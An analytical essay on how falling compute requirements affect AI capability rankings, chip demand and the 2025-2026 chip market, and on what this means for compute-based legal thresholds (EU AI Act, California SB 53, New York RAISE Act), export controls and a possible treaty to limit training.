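Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish between an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the compute it has. In their model, the developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first, and has more advanced capabilities by the time a developer with a moderate amount of compute catches up to that level. Compute could therefore still indicate which developer is ahead, even when it no longer indicates what any developer's models can do.

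Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The top model at the end of their data used nearly 5,000 times as much of it as the top model at the start. Better methods made a much larger difference to small models that reached a fixed score than to frontier models.

A ranking by compute is reliable only when the gaps are large. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same performance. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top in efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A company with a thousand times as much compute as a rival is very likely to have the better model, but a threefold lead is only weak evidence of that. Epoch AI estimated the compute of five leading developers at the end of 2025, and all were within a factor of three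 of one another.

The data from Mertens and colleagues also end in March 2025. Ho observes that models improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, so the share of performance that compute explains may have fallen since.

A ranking also doesn't help when the concern is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Once many developers can train a model that does this, the danger remains even if the largest developer has a better model.

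### The compute cost of better algorithms

Researchers need compute to find and test better methods, so the supply of chips also affects how fast training requirements fall. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 innovations behind the pre-training of the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

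Some of the most important work took little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.5 million times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still require a lot of hardware. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used computing power equal to about 50 H100s.

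For the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Computing performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this growth.

Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

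These figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scale and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the research took more compute than Barnett counted. But researchers under a cap would probably design experiments that use less compute. The calculation also gives every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few account for most of the gains.

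Inventing a method can also take much less compute than finding out how valuable it is. A researcher limited to eight H100s could have invented the transformer, but could not have tested it at the scales where its advantage over the LSTM becomes very large. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Such large-scale testing may be one reason why research seems to have taken most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

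If the trends Barnett measured continue to 2028, the median innovation that requires a significant number of operations will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could then slow research, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train 2025's leading models.

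## Whether efficiency lowers or raises demand for chips

If each AI task takes less compute every year, companies might stop increasing their chip purchases while people use more AI. A forecaster who watched chip sales would then miss most of the growth. For example, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If sales had stayed at that level in 2026, the stock would still have grown by 67%. If efficiency had also tripled, AI output could have grown fivefold despite flat sales.

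Whether sales do flatten depends largely on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper.

### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the original saving, as Jevons thought it had for coal, they call it the Jevons paradox.

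Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor g, so that each unit of AI output needs only 1/g as much hardware, and that the price falls by the same factor. The price elasticity of demand, e, describes how strongly customers respond: the amount of AI they want rises by a factor of g^e. Multiplying the two gives the effect on hardware:

**change in hardware demand = g^e × 1/g = g^(e−1)**

If efficiency improves fourfold and e is 0.5, customers use twice as much AI and demand for hardware halves. If e is 1.5, they use eight times as much and demand for hardware doubles. If e is 1, they use four times as much and demand for hardware stays the same.

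Demand for hardware can fall if companies keep part of the saving as profit. For example, if efficiency rises fourfold, elasticity is 1.5 and the price only halves, use rises 2.8-fold and demand for hardware falls by 29%.

Demand also grows for reasons other than price, such as better models and new users. If these would have multiplied use by d at constant prices, the formula becomes:

**change in hardware demand = d × g^(e−1)**

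With d = 3, g = 4 and e = 0.5, companies need 1.5 times as much hardware as before. Without the efficiency gain, they would have needed 3 times as much. Rising chip sales therefore don't prove that efficiency raises demand for chips.

A single elasticity is also a simplification, because demand responds to price more for some uses than for others. Few people would ask about the weather four times as often if the answer cost a quarter as much, but a company might give its coding agents many more tasks. Developers can also use the savings to improve quality, as they did when they moved to larger models that reason for longer.

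### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the growth of token supply and demand. It estimated that supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Its two measures of demand, Google's published token counts and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View, had both grown about tenfold in a year.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt this comparison. It does not know how large the models that processed the tokens were, so much of the growth may have come from small models that need little hardware. It also does not know how much longer the inputs had become. Prices changed during the period, which affected demand. Efficiency gains also complicate the comparison, because they make models of a given size more useful but let smaller models replace larger ones.

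Another problem is that the totals count only tokens that companies had the hardware to produce. If output grew tenfold and capacity at a fixed model size grew 3.4-fold, other changes must have supplied the remaining factor of 2.9. Companies may have used smaller models, moved chips from research to inference, or kept their chips busier. Agents' repeated inputs may also have added tokens that took little computation because the results were already cached. The tenfold figure therefore measures growth in use, and any unmet demand would be additional.

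These figures are not enough to calculate the elasticity either, because different elasticities are consistent with the same tenfold growth in use and 3.4-fold growth in hardware. Suppose the whole factor of 2.9 came from a fall in compute per token, and that prices fell by the same factor. If lower prices caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 2.1, and efficiency would have raised demand for chips. If use would have grown fivefold anyway, lower prices would account for only a doubling, the elasticity would be about 0.64, and efficiency would have lowered demand for chips.

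When a shortage will begin depends on the starting levels of use and capacity as well as their growth rates. Exponential View put total use at about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI's model implies that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could have handled about 180 billion a second for short requests, counting both inputs and outputs. If the 5 billion also includes inputs, use would take more than three years to catch up with that capacity at these growth rates.

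But companies were already rationing AI by then. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in March some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Many chips were busy with research or other kinds of AI, and providers have to handle peaks in traffic, so the capacity available to serve language models must have been far below the theoretical total. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told the magazine that companies seemed to prefer limiting use over raising prices.

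When customers are waiting for computing capacity, a company can sell what an efficiency gain frees, even if it does not cut its prices. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave an example in October 2026, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩* (2026). Microsoft's engineers had freed capacity by using processors and storage more efficiently, and the company put it into Foundry, its platform for AI models. Demand still exceeded supply.

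### Three ways sales and use can diverge

Chip sales and AI use could separate in three ways, each with its own signs:

| Pattern | Chip shipments | AI use | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven growth | Rise | Rises at a different rate | New chips are soon busy, and cloud revenue grows strongly |
| Stalled sales | Flat or falling | Rises | Each chip produces more, and existing chips stay busy |
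| Overbuilding | Rise | Lags behind capacity | Chips stand idle, rental prices fall and buyers cancel orders |

Chip sales can stall because buyers need no more chips or because they cannot get or install them. Chip rental prices help distinguish the two cases. They should fall if efficiency has made computing plentiful and rise if a shortage of factory capacity, power or building permits is limiting supply.

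Overbuilding is hard to recognise early, because a new data centre takes time to fill even when demand is strong. If capacity triples while the work only doubles, a third of the capacity will sit idle. Owners may at first describe it as room for growth, but they will eventually order fewer chips, which can stall sales. A forecaster who sees only the stalled sales could wrongly attribute them to efficiency.

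### DeepSeek and the fear of efficiency

In January 2025 investors suddenly took seriously the idea that chip sales might stall, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost much less to use. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but it was far below what investors expected a leading model to cost.

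On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox and predicted that use would soar as AI became cheaper.

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and $115.8 billion in the same quarter a year later. The investors who expected sales to shrink were wrong, at least over this period, but the figures do not show that Nadella was right about the cause. Reasoning models and agents use much more compute per task than earlier chatbots did, and might have driven sales up even if DeepSeek's methods had reduced the chips needed for each task.

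### The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 15% in October 2026 and 12% in November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). It was still 33% higher than at the start of the year because it had risen steeply before its peak in June.

This time the reasons investors gave had more to do with money and politics than with efficiency. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) describes how investors reacted in late October to slower growth in Google's search advertising and a sharp fall in Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment. Intel's shares fell 29% in a day after it forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers. Strong demand for AI hardware contributed to that fall, because it had made memory chips so expensive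 that computer sales were suffering.

In early November, the Democrats won the US midterm elections, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centre construction. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected for 2028. Investors also worried about returns on AI spending and about how smaller cloud companies would raise money at higher interest rates.

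International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026) also cites weaker forecasts for spending on AI chips and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned (he returned later that month). Nvidia's shares lost 25% in November, while those of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, lost less than 1%. Such a large difference would be surprising if investors had simply lowered their forecasts for all AI chips.

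Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, said that investors feared the spending boom had peaked, despite "a lack of any compelling evidence as yet". Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports that Wood saw a more specific danger in Nvidia's support for cloud start-ups that buy its chips. If Nvidia withdrew that support, the most speculative demand could disappear and the price of computing would fall, which would be a sign of overbuilding. Construction limits could instead stall chip sales because buyers had nowhere to install the chips, while better software let AI use keep growing.

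Share prices depend on interest rates and the profits investors expect over many years, so they can fall while chip shipments rise. The chip manufacturer TSMC reported record monthly revenue in November. Within days, its shares had fallen 9.7% over three trading sessions, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Booked a Record NT$587 Billion Month* (Phillips, 2026).

### What companies sold and spent

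The companies' own results are a better guide to volumes:

| Company and measure | Latest figure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data-centre revenue (quarter to 25 October) | $107.6 billion | +110% |
| TSMC, revenue (October) | NT$587 billion | +60% |
| Alphabet, Google Cloud revenue (third quarter) | $30.7 billion | More than doubled |
| Alphabet, capital spending (third quarter) | $51.4 billion | +114% |
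| Microsoft, Azure cloud revenue (third quarter) | $33.2 billion | +48% |
| Microsoft, cash capital spending (third quarter) | $39.4 billion | More than doubled |

Estimating computing power from revenue requires knowing how much computing power a dollar buys. If computing performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, Nvidia's data-centre customers received about three times as much computing power as a year earlier. This figure is rough because the revenue includes networking equipment. Even if performance per dollar had not improved, the amount would have doubled.

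TSMC's figure is less specific, because the company also makes chips for phones and computers. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026) attributes the October record partly to seasonal demand for new iPhones. TSMC's investment plans are better evidence of the demand it expects. In January it planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, and by October it had raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Heim points out that chip factories are financially ruinous when partly empty, so TSMC has a strong reason to avoid building too many.

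These results show that sales had not stalled by October. They are weaker evidence about November, because chips take months to make and deliver, and most of those shipped in October were ordered before the worst falls in share prices. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January, 12% more than in the previous quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, notes that the January quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would therefore rise by only about 4%, after a 20% rise in the previous quarter. But Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which it would be unlikely to accept if it expected sales to fall soon.

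The evidence that companies are not overbuilding is weaker. Cloud revenue is growing fast, and Hood suggests that Microsoft could have sold more computing than it had. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's total capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, but Hood blamed late deliveries of outside computing capacity. These statements come from a company that wants investors to approve of its spending, which is growing faster than Azure's revenue.

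Much of the demand also depends on borrowed or newly raised money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow. The company sold shares and debt to help cover the difference. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in spending commitments, about half of them due within five years, and some analysts doubt that its revenue will grow fast enough. If customers like Anthropic had to cut back, chips now in use could become surplus.

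The evidence from late 2026 indicates that chip shipments and AI use are both rising, with use measured in tokens probably rising faster. It is strong evidence that chip sales have not stalled over the past year and moderate evidence against overbuilding, but it is a much less certain guide to 2027.

Spending plans for 2027 suggest slower growth in the computing power added each year. In its 1 June newsletter, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. After the elections, the technology analyst Dan Ives still expected more than $1 trillion, but thought spending growth would peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). If spending reaches $1 trillion, the share spent on chips stays the same and performance per dollar improves by another 49%,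 these companies will add about 1.9 times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026. Since 2024, the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

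## Effects on legal thresholds, export controls and treaty verification

Efficiency gains affect legal thresholds, export controls and treaties differently because each depends on different steps between the sale of chips and a capable model. Legal thresholds depend on the last step, the relationship between the compute used to train a model and what the model can do. Export controls act on the first step, the sale of chips. A treaty to limit AI would depend on nearly every step, since inspectors would have to find the chips, establish what they were running and know how much training was dangerous.

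### Compute and revenue in three laws

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

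California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts both integer and floating-point operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

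New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two figures. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law as first enacted covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment in March 2026 replaced the spending test for companies with the revenue test. The amended text, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, also dropped distillation from the definition of a frontier model.

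| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No criterion | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly reports from a state office, starting in 2028 |

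The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is not directly connected to what a model can do. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on one training run but had not yet sold anything would have only the lighter duties.

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the removal of this power among several concessions to the bill's opponents. The Department of Technology now advises the legislature instead, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's office can write rules to implement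 the RAISE Act, but the compute figure is in the statute, so changing it would probably take a new law.

The Commission can move faster. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary, and it can do so by delegated act, which does not require a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to an update, and the consolidated text of 27 July kept the original 10^25.

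### What counts as training compute

To apply any of these thresholds, somebody has to add up the compute used to train a model. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods. One starts from the hardware and the other from the model's parameters, for example by counting 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token.

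The hardware method needs a figure for utilisation, which outsiders rarely know. If a developer uses 14,500 H100s for 100 days, the run comes to 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% of peak 8-bit speed, almost exactly 10^26 at 40%, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%. Even a regulator who knew exactly how many chips were used and when would need the developer's own records to tell whether the model was above California's threshold.

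A bigger difficulty is that developers often build on existing models. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine four techniques that can keep a capable model below a threshold:

- fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset
- reusing an existing model to help train a new one, as in distillation
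- expanding a small trained model into a larger one instead of starting from scratch
- using more compute for each answer.

The laws cover some of these techniques. California and New York count the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model, which covers the first technique and probably the third. An explanatory passage in the EU Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of the second. None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses to answer its users.

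Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, shows that California's rule on modified models is hard to apply. If a company fine-tunes Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the rule seems to require it to add the compute Alibaba used to its own. Alibaba has not disclosed that figure, so neither the company nor the regulator can calculate the total. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively and could count as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned the model for customer service. But if the law ignored Alibaba's compute, companies such as Cursor could offer models close to the frontier with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

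Curl also warns that a developer could avoid the law by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one. If one company does both, training the large model already makes it a frontier developer, so it would escape only the duties that would otherwise apply to the smaller model. A different company that distilled the same large model from its public output could escape the law entirely.

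### Whether compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds will probably fail even if everyone measures compute correctly. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Scaling laws can forecast how well a model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities it will have. Small, recent models also often outperform large, older ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM, an earlier model with 176 billion parameters.

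DeepSeek's models are a stronger example because they came close to the best models of their time. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, which is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Turning V3 into R1 took comparatively little further training.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter for models that regulators should examine more closely. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, but can test its abilities only once it exists and count its users only after release. Compute is also easy to measure, and outsiders can check it, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler think tests and risk assessments, rather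 than compute, should then determine what safeguards a model needs.

How well this defence works depends on the kind of error. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some extra testing and paperwork, whereas a dangerous model below it might not be examined at all. The EU can correct the second error because the Commission can designate a model whatever its compute. California and New York have no such power, so Heim and Koessler's argument supports the EU's design better than either state's. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

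### Raising or lowering the threshold

A compute threshold is useful as a filter only if it selects a manageable number of models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass that figure within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

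These numbers support part of each side's case. A regulator could examine thirty models individually, as Heim and Koessler's approach requires, but three hundred would be much harder, and many of them would by then be far behind the frontier. The counts also exclude efficient models such as R1, the ones that worry Hooker.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models. But Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^24 within two years to keep covering the same capability. A training run of that size takes only about 145 H100s for 100 days, which many companies and some universities could manage, and most of the models they trained would be harmless.

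Leaving the threshold alone has the opposite result. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but warns that a fixed figure will miss equally powerful models that need less compute. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which means the compute required would take more than four years to fall tenfold. At Ho's rate it would take one year, so the problem may be much more urgent than the foundation suggests.

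Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and others that the EU move to 10^26 and review the figure periodically. Another option is a threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

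But a threshold tied to the largest training run would quickly rise relative to the compute needed for a given dangerous capability. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the compute needed falls threefold, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and SB 53's stated aim is to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. A rising threshold suits both laws. It would not help against a specific ability, such as designing a biological weapon, that becomes cheaper to reproduce every year. To cover such an ability, a regulator would need a trigger based on capability or the power to designate individual models.

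### What export controls still limit

Export controls limit the total computing power that a country can buy, and so limit everything it does with AI. Officials can therefore apply them without knowing how much compute a dangerous model takes.

At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, and the United States had about seven times as many. If China's chips could have worked as one machine at 40% utilisation, they would have finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 hours. Export controls that leave a country with this much hardware cannot stop it from training a model of that size, and algorithmic progress will make the training even easier.

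The number of experiments a company can run is a more realistic limit. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could run about 2,500 experiments of 10^24 FLOP in a year, if it did nothing else. A rival with seven times the hardware could run more than 17,000. This difference matters most for methods that researchers can test only at large scale, and much less for the many innovations that need only a few chips.

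Export controls also limit inference. By Li's estimate, a country with a tenth of the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 3 to 6 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could run 190 million, which might be enough for most purposes. Its rivals could switch too, so they could still run many more agents.

Export controls therefore become less effective at denying a particular capability as it requires less computing power, but they can preserve a relative lead. If efficiency triples everywhere, both countries get three times as much from their chips and the sevenfold gap remains. Scarce chips give Chinese companies a stronger reason to look for better methods, and the gap in output would narrow if they found some that their American rivals lacked.

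The effect of export controls also depends on how officials define a restricted chip. Nvidia's H20 complied with US limits because of its low arithmetic speed, but it moves data from memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Because memory speed usually limits how fast a model generates text, the rules restricted training much more than inference.

### The dispute over chip controls

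Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. Smuggling makes them hard to enforce, and developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and more efficient inference. The article's main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite the controls. The article also argues that how much a country benefits from AI will depend on how widely the country uses it, and that small models are often enough for this.

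DeepSeek's V3 model shows that the first US export controls let powerful chips through, but it is weaker evidence of what a Chinese company could do without such chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but had slower links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the October 2022 controls and could sell it to China until the US government tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

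Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposite view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He considered DeepSeek's V3 model roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs, and argued that companies spend such savings on training better models. The number of chips would then still decide who leads, and well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of them. Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting a competitor. His argument also depends on leading models continuing to need large amounts of hardware, whereas Chatham House expects smaller, cheaper models to provide much of the value.

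Chatham House recommends keeping the export controls and combining them with compute thresholds, restrictions on what users can ask powerful models to do, and checks on who uses those models through the cloud. The objection about better algorithms applies at least as strongly to thresholds. If a country can reach a given capability with less compute, a limit on training runs no longer restricts that capability, but a limit on chips still restricts how many copies of the model the country can run.

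In May 2025, President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted access to American chips much more widely. His administration later relaxed controls on chips including Nvidia's H200 and put a 25% tariff on them. Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, officials review licence applications to sell such chips to China case by case, and the chips must fall within limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. One H200 has the arithmetic speed of nearly seven H20s, so allowing H200 sales could matter more than a modest change in the number of chips sold.

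Congress has pushed for tighter rules. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills. Also moving through Congress was the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing controls give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, a weakness the act addresses. The paper also finds that officials cannot stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

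### A treaty to limit training

A treaty would have to control the use of chips as well as their sale. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, sets out in *The Closing Window* what this would take:

- States ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
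- Monitoring of the hardware checks that nobody uses these chips for banned training.
- Governments track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- They restrict research that would weaken the limits, such as work on more efficient training.
- Each state can verify that the others are complying.

People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor.

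The size limit for exempt clusters is critical. Suppose states exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, a figure invented for illustration. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, such a cluster can perform about 1.1 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. If training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, that requirement must fall about 900-fold before an exempt cluster can train such a model in 100 days. This would take about six years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and three years if it falls tenfold. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this fall.

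Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to enforce such a regime, and rates how easily they could reverse each one. Four are reversible, including states refusing inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. Barnett considers the other five almost impossible to reverse. Algorithmic progress is one of these, because governments cannot make researchers forget a published method.

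Several of these failures make one another worse. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem if developers can spread one training run across many small sites, because each site can then stay below the limit for monitoring. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their maximum size, but a lower size limit would require inspectors to track many more machines. Internet providers could look for the data traffic that such training produces, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

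Research would be harder to police than chips. Barnett suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI research and interviewing them regularly. The approach would fail if these researchers moved to a country that refused to take part, and would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a similar ban in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), with an expert panel to keep its threshold up to date. The panel would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than earlier models, so it could act only after someone had trained the more efficient model. That delay is tolerable for a law that requires reports, but it is a serious weakness in a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

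### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Inspectors can focus on large sites to prevent training, but once the model exists, they also have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

Destroying the model would not solve this, because a government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during normal training, since they spread the model over many chips and regularly save its progress. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

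Restricting inference would also be more disruptive. If states trusted the monitoring, they could limit chips to approved models. Otherwise, they might have to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, ending the chips' useful work. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models because they may be unable to contain those models afterwards.

This distinction between training and inference may weaken as methods change. If a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute for each answer, dangerous use would also need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. But if a small cluster could train a dangerous model, training would be as hard to control as inference is now.

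### Objections to a treaty

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions whether the technology would be ready in time. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters that count a chip's operations, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. The total is 5.5 to 8 years. In the example of the exempt clusters, they could reach a dangerous capability in three to six years, so the limit might fail before the meters were widespread. In the meantime, states could rely on inspectors and other checks if they were willing to allow them.

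Governments may not be willing to accept international monitoring of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Washington opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and that President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Monitoring would require far less of governments than a ban on training. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite their deep distrust, but admits that today's leaders are unlikely to agree to anything similar.

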